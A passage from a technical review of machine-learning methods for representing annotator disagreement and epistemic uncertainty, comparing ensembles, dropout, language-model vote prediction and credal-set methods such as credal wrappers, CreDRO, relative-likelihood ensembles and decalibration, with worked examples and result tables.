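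Training per-annotator models also requires knowing who cast each vote, which rules out ChaosNLI. Epistemic uncertainty remains, because a model of one annotator can be wrong about that annotator, and the spread between models of different annotators doesn't reveal this. Training several multi-task networks would separate this uncertainty from annotator disagreement, since differences between heads within a network would represent disagreement, and differences between networks for the same annotator would represent epistemic uncertainty.

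### Early ensembles for natural language inference

Zhou and colleagues tested whether averaging helps on ChaosNLI. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-Large, a language model pretrained on general text, on 942,854 SNLI and MNLI items, using ten random starts. Each item has one label, which they regard as roughly an individual annotator's label. Such labels are enough in theory to learn the annotator distribution, but the network's predictions were far too confident. For the "Nothing changed" item it predicted (0.001, 0.007, 0.992), almost certain contradiction, although the majority label is neutral.

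They compared a deep ensemble with Monte Carlo dropout, which takes less computation because it needs only one network. Dropout switches off randomly chosen units during training. The Monte Carlo version also does this at prediction time and averages the varying outputs. Three other methods used 100 ChaosNLI items with all their votes. The first tuned the dropout rate on these items, the second rescaled the network's confidence by a single number, and the third trained a new network on the rescaled predictions for the whole training set. The table gives KL divergence from the annotators in nats, with accuracy in brackets.

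| Method | SNLI part | MNLI part |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform guess | 0.546 | 0.356 |
| Single network, average | 0.466 (78.6%) | 0.802 (63.2%) |
| Deep ensemble | 0.421 (79.4%) | 0.732 (62.6%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.329 (78.5%) | 0.581 (62.3%) |
| Monte Carlo dropout, tuned rate | 0.215 (74.7%) | 0.330 (49.8%) |
| Rescaled confidence | 0.173 (78.6%) | 0.187 (63.2%) |
| New network on rescaled predictions | 0.180 (78.4%) | 0.188 (63.7%) |
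| Estimate for humans | 0.041 (94%) | 0.038 (86%) |

The ensemble improved on the average single network, but only slightly. Some improvement was almost inevitable because the logarithm is concave, which means an averaged prediction never has a higher KL divergence from the annotators' label distribution than its members have on average. Only the size of the gain is therefore informative. On the MNLI part, the ensemble remained much worse than a uniform guess. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the members were too alike because they all started from the same pre-trained model.

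Dropout did better on KL divergence, but this does not show that its runs behave like a panel of people. On the MNLI part, raising the dropout rate from 0.1 to 0.3 reduced the divergence from 0.581 to 0.330, while accuracy fell by more than 12 points. A higher rate adds noise, which flattens the averaged prediction. As with label smoothing, lower confidence alone brings the predictions closer to the votes, which is why rescaling by one number beat both averaging methods.

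Talman and colleagues looked for a method that takes less compute than training several networks. They fine-tuned the smaller RoBERTa-base on majority labels and averaged its weights over the course of training to get a single network. A second version, SWAG, fits a Gaussian distribution around the average weights, draws 20 networks from it, and averages their predictions. Each test item had five votes.

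On SNLI, accuracy was 90.8 percent without averaging, 91.5 percent with averaged weights and 91.6 percent with SWAG. Cross-entropy against the annotators' votes fell in the same order, from 0.83 to 0.75 to 0.69. On MNLI items from familiar genres, it fell from 0.87 to 0.80 to 0.73. It fell most, from 1.13 to 0.90 to 0.80, when a model trained on SNLI was tested on MNLI.

The authors conclude that modelling uncertainty about the weights helps to capture annotator disagreement, but their results also fit a simpler explanation. About half of the gain on SNLI and MNLI came from a single averaged network, which has no members to disagree. Less confident predictions could account for much of the rest, as in the dropout experiment, and the study does not compare SWAG with simple rescaling.

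### Language models as predictors of the votes

Large language models can predict a label distribution without training on the task, either through the probabilities they assign to possible answers or through repeated sampling. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) summarizes earlier findings that these distributions partly match human disagreement and that the match varies between models. This fits the estimate above that 32 language models together are worth only two to four human votes.

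Chen and colleagues tested whether reasoning before answering helps by measuring the answer probabilities of seven open models, with 20 to 70 billion parameters, before and after each wrote out its reasoning. They scored the probabilities by Jensen–Shannon divergence, the square of the distance that Nie and colleagues used. On the MNLI part of ChaosNLI, the divergence ranged from 0.077 to 0.095 before reasoning and from 0.072 to 0.083 afterwards. It fell for six of the seven models, although accuracy fell for five.

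These divergences are still high. Based on the distances that Zhou and colleagues list, a uniform guess would have a divergence of at least 0.09 on the same data, if the figures use natural logarithms. The distributions before reasoning were thus hardly closer to the annotators than a uniform guess, and reasoning improved them only modestly.

Chen and colleagues also gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On the MNLI part, the choice of reasoning text explained 99 percent of the variation in accuracy. It explained only 9 percent of the variation in divergence, while the choice of model reading the text explained 83 percent. The reasoning therefore largely determines the top answer, while the probabilities of the remaining answers depend mostly on the model.

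Training on the task can bring a model's predictions much closer to the annotators' distribution of labels. In *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026) sampled 40 answers for each of 2,000 GoEmotions comments from GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B. These models' average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the annotators was between 0.45 and 0.59 bits, compared with 0.30 for a RoBERTa-base model fine-tuned on GoEmotions. Their entropy correlation was between 0.20 and 0.24, compared with 0.47 for the RoBERTa model.

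Sampling more randomly lowered the divergence of all four models, but GPT-5.4-mini's entropy correlation stayed at about 0.21. Like a higher dropout rate, it made the answers more varied without showing which comments people disagree about. The comparison is limited because all four models are small or low-cost, each comment had only three to five human labels, and the fine-tuned model may have trained on some of the test comments.

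Language models do better when given particular annotators' labels for other items. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola et al., 2025) describes a public competition on learning from disagreement, in which 15 teams submitted predictions. The four datasets cover sarcasm, irony, paraphrases and NLI, and the NLI dataset uses the first-round labels from VariErr. One task was to predict each item's soft label, and the other was to predict each annotator's label.

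In one paraphrase item, four annotators rated how close "Have you seen an alien craft?" is to "Have you ever seen an alien?" on a scale from −5 to 5, and answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. For such scales, the organisers used a distance that also depends on how far apart two ratings are, so mistaking a 4 for a 5 is penalised less than mistaking a −3 for a 5. For the irony data, they used Manhattan distance, which is twice the total variation distance.

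Several teams predicted each annotator's labels and then combined the predictions. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model examples of an annotator's earlier labels, asked for that person's label on a new item, and found that the resulting soft labels were competitive. Another team first trained a language model on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement, then gave it as many of the annotator's own examples as would fit in the prompt. The winning entry for soft labels on the irony data used a smaller model, XLM-R, which is a multilingual relative of RoBERTa. One team found that averaging several answers from a language model reliably improved its predictions, but selecting the best one did not.

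### When members become too alike

An ensemble can only reveal epistemic uncertainty if its members are free to differ. Designs that use fewer computing resources often limit these differences by sharing weights. In BatchEnsemble, for example, members share large weight matrices, which each member rescales with its own small vectors. According to Gillis and Trappenberg, work from 2026 shows that these members behave almost identically, so the ensemble acts more like a single network.

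Large members can have the same problem without sharing any weights. In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Kirsch (2024) starts with the case where each member is itself the average of many networks. As these groups grow, every group's average approaches the same limit, and the mutual information between groups falls to zero. The individual networks disagree as much as before, but averaging within each group hides their disagreement. Kirsch confirmed this with 24 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, treated first as 24 separate members, then as 12 pairs, and so on up to two groups of 12. Mutual information shrank as the groups grew, and became less useful for recognising images unlike the training data.

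Kirsch proposes that a wide network may resemble such a group, because it averages over many internal units. In ensembles of ten small networks trained on handwritten digits, mutual information fell as the networks became wider, while accuracy stayed about the same. This is consistent with the proposal but doesn't prove it. Mutual information remained useful despite the lower values, since the wider ensembles were slightly better at telling digits from pictures of clothing.

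The effect comes from making the members larger. Adding more independently trained networks to an ordinary ensemble doesn't make the existing ones more similar. If mutual information falls after someone replaces small members with large ones, the ensemble has not necessarily learned more about how people vote. A threshold for "too uncertain" that worked for the small members would have to be set again.

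## Turning ensemble predictions into credal sets

An ensemble's predictions are a few points in the probability triangle, but a credal set is a region. Building one therefore requires a rule for which distributions between and around the points also count as plausible. Suppose three members predict (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) for entailment, neutral and contradiction.

### Class-wise intervals and the convex hull

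Under one rule, each label gets an interval from the lowest to the highest probability that any member gives it. In the example, the intervals are 0.4 to 0.6 for entailment, 0.2 to 0.5 for neutral and 0.1 to 0.3 for contradiction. The credal set contains every distribution whose probabilities all lie within their intervals. The three intervals form a box, and the set is the slice of the box where the probabilities add up to 1, which here is a pentagon. Three of its corners are the members' predictions, and no member predicted the other two, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.4, 0.3, 0.3).

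The other rule takes the convex hull, which consists of all weighted averages of the members' predictions. In the example, the hull is a triangle with a member at each corner, and (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) lies outside it. Only one member gives entailment 0.6, and that member gives neutral 0.3, not 0.2. Any average that includes another member gives entailment less than 0.6. The hull always lies inside the interval set, and here it covers 57 percent of that set's area. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) points out that the two rules give the same set when there are only two labels, as in QualityMRI.

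Intervals are larger because they don't record which probabilities occurred together. But the hull of a small ensemble can be too thin to be useful. The annotators' distribution for the "Nothing changed" item lay on the line segment between (0.02, 0.90, 0.08) and (0.07, 0.55, 0.38). If one of the 100 annotators had switched from neutral to entailment, the distribution would have missed the segment but stayed within the intervals. The problem gets worse with more labels. CIFAR-10H has ten labels, so the space of distributions has nine dimensions, but the hull of five members has at most four.

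Löhr and colleagues use intervals, acknowledge that this makes the sets larger than necessary, and expect hulls to be more efficient. However, their efficiency measure gives both the same score, because it depends only on the average width of the intervals and the hull has the same lowest and highest probability for every label. In the example, the average width is 0.23 under both rules.

Intervals also take less computation. Wang, Faza and colleagues needed 308 seconds with hulls and 124 seconds with intervals to find the highest and lowest entropy in each set for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images.

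### Sets from an ordinary ensemble

Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, apply the interval rule to a trained ensemble, without retraining or additional labels. An interval of 0.2 to 0.5 for "neutral" estimates the share of annotators who would choose that label, provided the ensemble members were trained on individual votes or soft labels rather than majority labels.

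The interval's width is meant to reflect that a few predictions are limited evidence and may conflict. In an example from Wang and colleagues, three weather forecasts give the probability of rain as 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, and the wrapper outputs the interval from 0.1 to 0.7.

Some uses still require a single prediction. The midpoints of the intervals won't do, because they need not add up to 1. In the opening example they are 0.5, 0.35 and 0.2, a total of 1.05. The wrapper instead moves the same fraction t of the way up every interval:

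t = (1 − sum of the lower bounds) / (sum of the widths)

Here t is 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43, and the prediction is about (0.49, 0.33, 0.19), close to the plain average of (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). Wang and colleagues prefer this method to averaging because it uses the bounds and treats all labels alike. Two years later, however, Wang, Faza and colleagues used the plain average and called the choice an open problem.

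A drawback of the wrapper is that adding a member can widen an interval but never narrow it. Credal sets from 20 members therefore tend to be larger than those from five, even if the networks are equally good, and a single badly trained member can determine a bound.

Credal ensembling, by Nguyen, Zhang and Destercke (2025), in *Credal Ensembling in Multi-Class Classification*, removes such outliers. Nguyen (2024), in *Credal ensembling in multi-class classification*, a talk on the method, sets out the steps. For each item, the method finds a representative distribution, the one with the smallest total distance to the members' predictions. If the distance is squared Euclidean distance, this is the average. The method then drops a chosen share of the members farthest from it and takes the convex hull of the rest. (The literature calls the setting for this share α, but it has nothing to do with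 the plausibility threshold.)

In the example, the member that predicted (0.4, 0.5, 0.1) is farthest from the average. Dropping it shrinks the interval for neutral from 0.2–0.5 to 0.2–0.3, and no remaining member gives neutral the highest probability. The interval's width then reflects the spread of the more typical members. The whole procedure, including the cross-validation that chooses how many members to drop, needs only one label per item.

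Dropping members made a large difference in Nguyen's experiments, which used random forests of 100 decision trees on six small datasets. The method predicted every label that was the most probable under at least one distribution in the credal set, and a correct prediction scored lower if it included more labels. Scores ranged from 15 to 71 out of 100 with all 100 trees in the hull, and from 69 to 99 with a tuned share of the trees and KL divergence as the distance. The full hull of so many trees is probably large enough that many labels are the most probable somewhere in it.

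However, this tuning rewards predicting the right label, which does not ensure that the set contains the annotators' distribution. Distance from the average is also a poor test of whether a prediction is wrong. Suppose 60 members predict (0.6, 0.4, 0) and 40 predict (0, 0.4, 0.6). Dropping the farthest 40 percent removes all 40 minority predictions and shrinks the set to a single point, even though the two groups' predictions differ widely.

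Both methods must run every ensemble member for every prediction. In *Credal Ensemble Distillation for Uncertainty Quantification*, Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by training one network to output the class-wise intervals.

### Networks that output intervals

In credal deep ensembles, each network produces an interval by itself. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification*, give the last layer two outputs per label, a midpoint m and a half-length h that cannot be negative. A modified softmax turns these into probabilities. The bounds for label i are

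lower = exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) / (exp(mᵢ − hᵢ) + Σ exp(mₖ))

upper = exp(mᵢ + hᵢ) / (exp(mᵢ + hᵢ) + Σ exp(mₖ))

where the sums run over the other labels. For example, let exp(m) be 3, 2 and 1 for the three labels, and exp(h) be 1.5 for each. An ordinary softmax would give (0.50, 0.33, 0.17). The intervals are 0.40 to 0.60, 0.25 to 0.43 and 0.12 to 0.23.

The loss has two parts. The first is the usual cross-entropy, calculated from the upper bounds over the whole batch. The second is the cross-entropy of the lower bounds, calculated only over the examples with the highest loss, typically half the batch. The upper bound reflects the optimistic assumption that future data will resemble the training data, and the lower bound reflects the pessimistic assumption that hard cases will be more common. The width of the interval between them is meant to express ignorance of how far future data will differ from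 the training data.

Wang and colleagues observed that the intervals collapse to single values if the lower bounds learn from the whole batch. This happens because the loss for an item then falls as the product of the two bounds for its label rises, and for any given midpoint this product is largest when the half-length is zero. In the example, the interval for the first label gives 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24, and the single value gives 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Any width must therefore come from treating the hard items differently. That may not be enough to keep the intervals wide, since Löhr and colleagues found that these networks predicted little more than a point.

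The final step averages the networks' intervals, which can hide disagreement between the networks. If one network predicts 0.88 to 0.92 for entailment and another predicts 0.08 to 0.12, the average is 0.48 to 0.52, which looks like a precise estimate of an even split. The credal wrapper's rule would give 0.08 to 0.92 for the same bounds.

This loss requires exactly one label per item. The upper bounds can sum to more than 1 and the lower bounds to less, so neither set is a distribution that could be matched to a soft label. Löhr and colleagues trained every method they compared on labels drawn from the votes, which meets this requirement.

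### Members trained under different assumptions

A Bayesian neural network starts from a prior over its weights and updates it with the training data to get a posterior. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* describes a generalisation that starts from a set of candidate priors. Updating each prior gives a set of posteriors, and hence a set of predictions.

A simpler example uses vote counts instead of a network. Two of the original five votes on the "Nothing changed" item were for neutral. Suppose each prior adds one extra vote, and the priors differ in how that vote is split among the labels. The estimate for neutral then lies between 2/6 and 3/6. If we use the later 100 votes instead, 76 of which were for neutral, it lies between 76/101 and 77/101, so the choice of prior hardly matters.

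The width of the range in this example shows only how much the answer depends on the prior. It leaves out sampling error, which is reflected in the spread of each posterior, because the range includes only the posterior averages. The range from the five votes, 0.33 to 0.50, is well below the later share of 0.76.

*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning (2023)* applies the idea to neural networks and needs only a single label per example. According to *A Structured Review of Literature on Uncertainty in Machine Learning & Deep Learning (2024)*, the method varies both the priors and the likelihoods, which are the assumptions about how the model generates labels.

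The set can also yield a cautious list of labels. For each distribution that generates the set, one finds the smallest group of labels whose probabilities add up to at least, say, 80 percent, and then combines the groups. In the opening example, the group is entailment and neutral for two members and entailment and contradiction for the third, so the list contains all three labels. The combined list has a total probability of at least 80 percent under every distribution in the hull.

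Wang, Faza and colleagues object that this approach needs about as much computation as an ensemble of Bayesian networks, and that its priors still depend on random initialisation. They also object to the credal wrapper and credal ensembling, because when ensemble members differ only in their initialisation, the differences between their predictions mainly reflect chance in training.

Their alternative, CreDRO, trains each member for a different degree of change between training and future data. It uses distributionally robust optimization, which minimises the worst-case loss within a permitted range of such changes. In practice, each member learns from a different share of every batch, chosen from the items with the highest loss. With five members and the default setting, the shares are 50, 62.5, 75, 87.5 and 100 percent. The high-loss items stand in for groups that are rare in the training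 data but may be common later. CreDRO then applies the interval rule to the members' predictions. Training took only 5 percent longer than for an ordinary ensemble.

The width is meant to show how much the prediction depends on the assumed change and on random starts. On contested items, it can also reflect the annotators' disagreement. Suppose every training item had the split (0.04, 0.76, 0.20), and each label were one randomly drawn vote. A network that predicts this split correctly has its highest losses on the minority votes, so a member trained on the half of the votes with the highest losses gets too many minority votes. That member's best prediction is the most even distribution in which no label exceeds its true share divided by the share of votes used, here one half.

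| Share of votes used | Best prediction (entailment, neutral, contradiction) |
|---|---|
| 100% | (0.04, 0.76, 0.20) |
| 75% | (0.05, 0.68, 0.27) |
| 50% | (0.08, 0.52, 0.40) |

The interval for neutral would run from 0.52 to 0.76, however much data the members had. If the annotators were unanimous, it would have zero width. Soft labels avoid this distortion because an item's target is then the same no matter which items a member learns from. CreDRO can use soft labels, since its members output ordinary distributions. Sampled votes also distort the lower bounds of credal deep ensembles in this way, but the loss for those ensembles does not allow soft labels.

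Wang, Faza and colleagues tested a related case by replacing 10 or 20 percent of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones. CreDRO remained better at recognising unfamiliar images than a variant that gave extra weight to randomly chosen items. They argue that wrong labels cause erratic losses, so mislabelled items do not make up most of the hardest items for long. This argument is less reassuring for annotator disagreement, which recurs on the same kinds of items.

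### A separate output for disagreement

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) describes CREDENCE, a concept bottleneck model that uses different parts to predict disagreement and ignorance. A concept bottleneck model first predicts attributes a person can understand, such as whether a restaurant review praises the service, and then derives the final label from them.

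A pretrained language model converts the text into numbers, and five small networks, called heads, each predict a probability for every attribute. The heads differ in design so that their predictions vary. For each attribute, the lowest and highest probabilities form the interval, and the variance of all five is the measure of ignorance. A further output learns to predict how much annotators disagree. Training it requires labels from several annotators for each item, but the model needs no labels to make predictions.

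The table compares a small version of CREDENCE, built on the language model DistilBERT, with a deep ensemble. CEBaB contains restaurant reviews, and HateXplain contains potentially hateful posts. The correlations are between the measure of ignorance and the model's errors, and between the measure of disagreement and the annotators' disagreement.

| Dataset | Method | Accuracy | Ignorance and errors | Predicted and actual disagreement |
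|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB | Deep ensemble | 71.1% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| CEBaB | CREDENCE | 68.2% | 0.25 | 0.74 |
| GoEmotions | Deep ensemble | 48.2% | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| GoEmotions | CREDENCE | 45.3% | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| HateXplain | Deep ensemble | 74.5% | 0.20 | 0.27 |
| HateXplain | CREDENCE | 72.1% | 0.23 | 0.41 |

CREDENCE tracks both quantities better but is somewhat less accurate. The large gain on CEBaB is hard to interpret, because Mukherjee and colleagues measured disagreement there by the share of annotators who marked an attribute as "unknown". If a review never mentions noise, annotators can all agree that the noise level is unknown. CREDENCE also has an output trained for this purpose, so we should expect some advantage.

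Mukherjee and colleagues argue that the two signals cannot collapse into one because they come from different parameters. Separate parameters keep the signals from being identical by construction, but both rely on the same representation of the text, so they can still rise and fall together. The disagreement output is also a single number without an interval, so it does not show how uncertain that estimate is. For a yes-or-no attribute, heads trained on vote shares could provide both an estimate of disagreement and its uncertainty. An interval of 0.45 to 0.55 would mean that the heads all predict an almost even split among annotators.

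### Sets or distributions over distributions

All these methods assume that a region is a good way to represent ignorance. Supporters of credal sets, including Löhr and colleagues, object to the Bayesian alternative because even weighting all label distributions equally is an assumption. With three labels, for example, equal weights imply a 75 percent probability that some label has more than half the votes. Someone who knows nothing about an item has no reason to believe this, and the full triangle, which contains every possible label distribution without weighting them, does not imply it.

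Another argument for credal sets is that they keep the predictions of a minority of members. Weighted averaging can suppress these predictions even when they are right, as Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues note in their case for the wrapper.

However, a credal set discards information about how the members' predictions are distributed. If four members give neutral a probability of 0.5 and one gives it 0.9, the interval is the same as if the five predictions were spread evenly between those values. But the weights in an ordinary ensemble are not strong evidence either. Each of five members gets a weight of 20 percent because there are five of them, even though no one has found them equally credible. The choice of which members to include in a set is also arbitrary.

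*Set-based v.s. Distribution-based Representations of Epistemic Uncertainty* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two representations experimentally. Earlier comparisons had used different networks for each, so better networks could have explained the results. This study built both from the same predictions, giving each prediction equal weight to form the distribution and applying the interval rule to form the set. It covered six ways of producing the predictions, including deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout, with ten runs each.

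Comparing the two forms requires a number for each item's epistemic uncertainty. For weighted predictions, the study used mutual information, the variance of each label's probability summed over labels, and a Wasserstein measure, which is the smallest total distance from the members to one common distribution. For credal sets, the most common measure is the highest entropy in the set minus the lowest. In the opening example, this difference is 0.28 bits (1.57 − 1.30, subtracted before rounding), while the mutual information of the same three predictions is 0.08 bits.

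The entropy difference ignores much of a set's shape. With two labels, the intervals from 0.5 to 1 and from 0 to 1 get the same value. The generalised Hartley measure avoids this by measuring how much probability the set leaves unassigned. In the opening example, the lower bounds assign 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.7 to single labels. Of the remaining 0.3, 0.1 must go to entailment or neutral, 0.1 must go to neutral or contradiction, and 0.1 can go to any label. Multiplying each part by the base-2 logarithm of the number of labels it could go to, then adding the results, gives 0.36 bits. The third measure for sets, maximum mean imprecision, is the largest gap between the upper and lower probability of any group of labels, here 0.3.

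The table gives average results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The rejection column shows average accuracy as the most uncertain images are progressively removed. The detection column shows how often an unfamiliar image (a photo of a house number) gets a higher uncertainty than a familiar one.

| Measure | Form | Rejection | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | Weighted | 0.981 | 0.766 |
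| Summed variance | Weighted | 0.982 | 0.769 |
| Wasserstein measure | Weighted | 0.982 | 0.817 |
| Entropy difference | Set | 0.976 | 0.780 |
| Generalised Hartley | Set | 0.982 | 0.830 |
| Maximum mean imprecision | Set | 0.982 | 0.804 |

In detection, the choice of measure mattered more than the choice between sets and weights. The best and worst measures for the same form differed by about 0.05, but the best measures for the two forms differed by only 0.013. The generalised Hartley measure had the highest average in all four main detection comparisons. The Wasserstein measure ranked first in statistical tests on all four main rejection comparisons, but its average lead over the Hartley measure was never more than 0.0003. The Hartley measure becomes impractical with many labels because it requires a calculation for every possible group of them. There are 8 groups for three labels, 1,024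 for ten and over a million for twenty.

These results weaken any general claim that one form is better, but they do not show which one represents annotator disagreement more faithfully. The study tested only interval sets and equal weights, and evaluated them on classification errors and unfamiliar images, not on votes. Sets are more practical for vote data because one can check directly whether a set contains the annotators' distribution, whereas weighted predictions require first choosing a region of the triangle to represent them. Both forms are too narrow if the ensemble members are too alike, so Löhr and colleagues stop training each member at a different relative likelihood.

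## Training members to a chosen level of plausibility

The width of a credal set should show how far a prediction could move before it clearly conflicted with the training data. The differences between members of an ordinary ensemble don't show this, because the members are all trained to fit the same data as well as possible and differ only by chance.

Say a coin lands heads in six of ten tosses, and a model of it has a single adjustable number p, the probability of heads. However many such models we train from different starting values, they all end at the best fit, p = 0.6, so the interval from the lowest to the highest prediction has no width. Ten thousand tosses with 60 percent heads would give the same interval, although we would then know far more about the coin. The predictions of neural networks do vary somewhat, but Löhr and colleagues observe that ensemble members still tend to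 cluster around the best fit, and they cite earlier work in which ensembles became less diverse during training unless the method encouraged diversity.

### Relative likelihood and the plausible set

Their remedy is to look on purpose for models that fit somewhat worse than the best one but are still believable. The likelihood of a model h is the product of the probabilities that it gives to the training labels:

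L(h) = Π p(yᵢ | xᵢ, h)

Dividing by the likelihood of the best model gives the relative likelihood, a number between 0 and 1. The plausible set contains every model whose relative likelihood is at least the plausibility threshold α:

{h : L(h) / L(best) ≥ α}

Each model in this set predicts one distribution for a given item, and together these distributions form the item's credal set. At α = 1, only the best model counts as plausible. Lowering α adds models without removing any, so the credal set never shrinks. The idea needs no prior and goes back to a 1962 paper by the statistician Allan Birnbaum.

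Löhr and colleagues illustrate the threshold with ten tosses of a fair coin that give six heads. The likelihood is p⁶(1 − p)⁴, which is 0.00119 at the best estimate of 0.6 and 0.00098 at the true value of 0.5. The true value therefore has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so it is implausible at α = 0.9 but plausible at α = 0.8. The last column of the table gives the chance that ten new tosses of the same coin would produce an interval containing 0.5.

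| α | Plausible values of p after six heads | Width | Chance of containing 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.528 to 0.669 | 0.14 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.495 to 0.699 | 0.20 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 0.323 to 0.838 | 0.51 | 89% |

As the table shows, α is not a confidence level, and a threshold of 0.9 is much stricter than it sounds. For simple models with plenty of data, Wilks' theorem can be used to convert α to a confidence level. With one unknown number, α = 0.15 corresponds to about 95 percent confidence. With two, such as the shares of three labels on a single item, the confidence is 1 − α, so α = 0.2 corresponds to 80 percent. Large neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, and no such conversion is available for them.

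### The training algorithm

Nobody can list all the plausible settings of a network's weights, so Löhr and colleagues train a small number of networks that differ in how well they fit:

1. Train one network as well as possible and record its likelihood on the training data. This network stands in for the best model.
2. Choose α and the number of members, and space the target relative likelihoods evenly from α up to 1. With α = 0.6 and five members, the targets are 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, and the best network is the fifth member.
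3. Give each of the other members random starting weights, then bias it strongly towards one label. The label changes from member to member, so that every label gets its turn.
4. Train each member until its relative likelihood reaches its target, and stop.

The members' predictions then give an interval for each label, as in the credal wrapper. The experiments used 20 members. The paper also gives a version of the algorithm that spaces the targets slightly closer together, so the five targets would be 0.60, 0.68, 0.76, 0.84 and 0.92. The published results fit the version in the list better, because one member has the same accuracy at nearly every α, as a reused best network would.

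Training needs only one label per item. The method takes about as much computation as an ordinary ensemble, minus whatever early stopping saves. The main extra computation comes from changing α, since Löhr and colleagues trained a new ensemble for each value.

### Why the starting bias matters

A classifier's last layer computes a score, or logit, for each label, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. Each logit includes a bias, a constant that is the same for every item. In a technique called ToBias, Löhr and colleagues set the bias for each member's assigned label to 100. This is much larger than anything else in the last layer, so before training, each member predicts its assigned label with near certainty for every item, which places it at a corner of the probability triangle.

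The first credal set is therefore the whole triangle, which correctly describes an ensemble that has learned nothing, and it shrinks as the members learn. Without the bias, untrained networks all predict close to an even split, so their first credal set is a small patch in the centre that grows during training. Such a small set wrongly suggests good evidence that people disagree about every item.

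The bias also determines which plausible models the members reach. A coin model that starts at p = 0.5 already has a relative likelihood of 0.82, so with a target of 0.8 it would not train at all. With a target of 0.9 it would stop at 0.528, because it approaches the best fit from below and never reaches the equally plausible values above 0.6. With a target of 0.8, a model that starts near 0 stops at 0.495 and one that starts near 1 stops at 0.699, which are the two ends of the plausible interval.

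A network can be wrong in far more ways than a coin model, so starting the members with a bias does not guarantee that they reach the edges of the plausible set. Löhr and colleagues leave open how many members a good approximation needs. The size of the bias must also be chosen. A bias of 5 would put about 99 percent of the probability on one of three labels, but training can undo a small bias quickly, which is probably why smaller values gave lower coverage. With a bias of 500, some members seem never to have reached their targets.

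### Total or average likelihood

The definition of relative likelihood multiplies probabilities over the whole training set, so even a low threshold is very strict. A threshold of 0.2 allows a total loss at most 1.61 nats (−ln 0.2) above that of the best model. This is 0.0008 nats per item for a training set of 2,000 items, which is too small to notice in the predictions, and 0.00003 nats per image for the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10.

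The members that Löhr and colleagues describe are much weaker than that. At α = 0.2, their weakest CIFAR-10 member classified only 49 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 94 percent for the best network, so it cannot be within 0.00003 nats per image of the best fit. These accuracies make sense only if the training procedure compares average likelihoods per item. A ratio of 0.2 then means that, on a typical item, the member gives the correct label about a fifth of the probability that the best network gives it.

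This changes the meaning of α. Under the original definition, more data narrows the plausible set. At α = 0.8, the interval for the coin runs from 0.495 to 0.699 after ten tosses, and from about 0.59 to 0.61 after a thousand tosses with the same share of heads. If the threshold applies to the average per toss, the interval is 0.28 to 0.87 for any number of tosses with that share of heads. A set built this way still shows where the members disagree, but its width no longer measures how much evidence there is. It is better to treat α as a setting that controls the size of the sets, and to choose its value by testing.

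The result also depends on the best network not memorising its training labels. If each item keeps one fixed vote as its label and the best network memorises them all, its likelihood is close to 1. A model that predicted every annotator distribution perfectly would have a lower likelihood, because some of the labels are minority votes. With ChaosNLI's average entropy of 0.93 bits, this true model's average relative likelihood per item would be 2 to the power of −0.93, or 0.52, so the method would reject it as implausible at α = 0.6. If the relative likelihood were instead multiplied over 2,000 items, it would be practically zero. Drawing a new vote for each item in every epoch should reduce this problem.

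A sufficiently flexible network can match the best model on every training item and still predict anything for a new one. The exact plausible set for such networks would barely constrain predictions for new items, even at a high α, so any usable method must limit the models it considers. Relative-likelihood ensembles do so implicitly, because they contain only networks that training passes through after starting from the corners. Two methods from 2026 set this limit explicitly, and both need only one trained network.

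### Decalibration

A ToBias member that stops early overrates its assigned label on most items. *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (Hofman, Löhr and colleagues, 2026) proposes applying the same kind of distortion directly to a finished network. Decalibration, the reverse of calibration, deliberately makes the network's probabilities less accurate until the total likelihood on the training data has fallen to α times its original value.

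The method adds a number t to the logit of one label k and leaves the other logits alone:

pₖ(x; t) = exp(zₖ + t) / (exp(zₖ + t) + Σ exp(zⱼ))

Here the z are the network's logits for item x, and the sum runs over the other labels. The same t applies to every item, and it multiplies the odds of label k by exp(t). A shift is allowed as long as

Σ [log p(yₙ; t) − log p(yₙ; 0)] ≥ log α

where the sum runs over the training items and p(yₙ; t) is the shifted probability of item n's label. The left side is the change in the total log-likelihood.

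This change is a concave function of t with a single peak, so the allowed shifts form one interval around zero. For every item, the probability of label k rises steadily with t, so its lowest and highest plausible values are at the two ends of that interval. Bisection finds each end by repeatedly testing whether a shift is within the budget and halving the remaining range until the answer is precise enough. With K labels there are 2K shifts to find, and applying them to a new item takes almost no computation.

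For the coin at α = 0.8, the allowed shifts run from −0.43 to 0.44 and give the same interval as before, 0.495 to 0.699. For a network, suppose the allowed shifts for the neutral class run from −0.5 to 0.5. An item with a predicted probability of 0.60 for neutral then gets the interval 0.48 to 0.71, and an item with a predicted probability of 0.98 gets 0.97 to 0.99.

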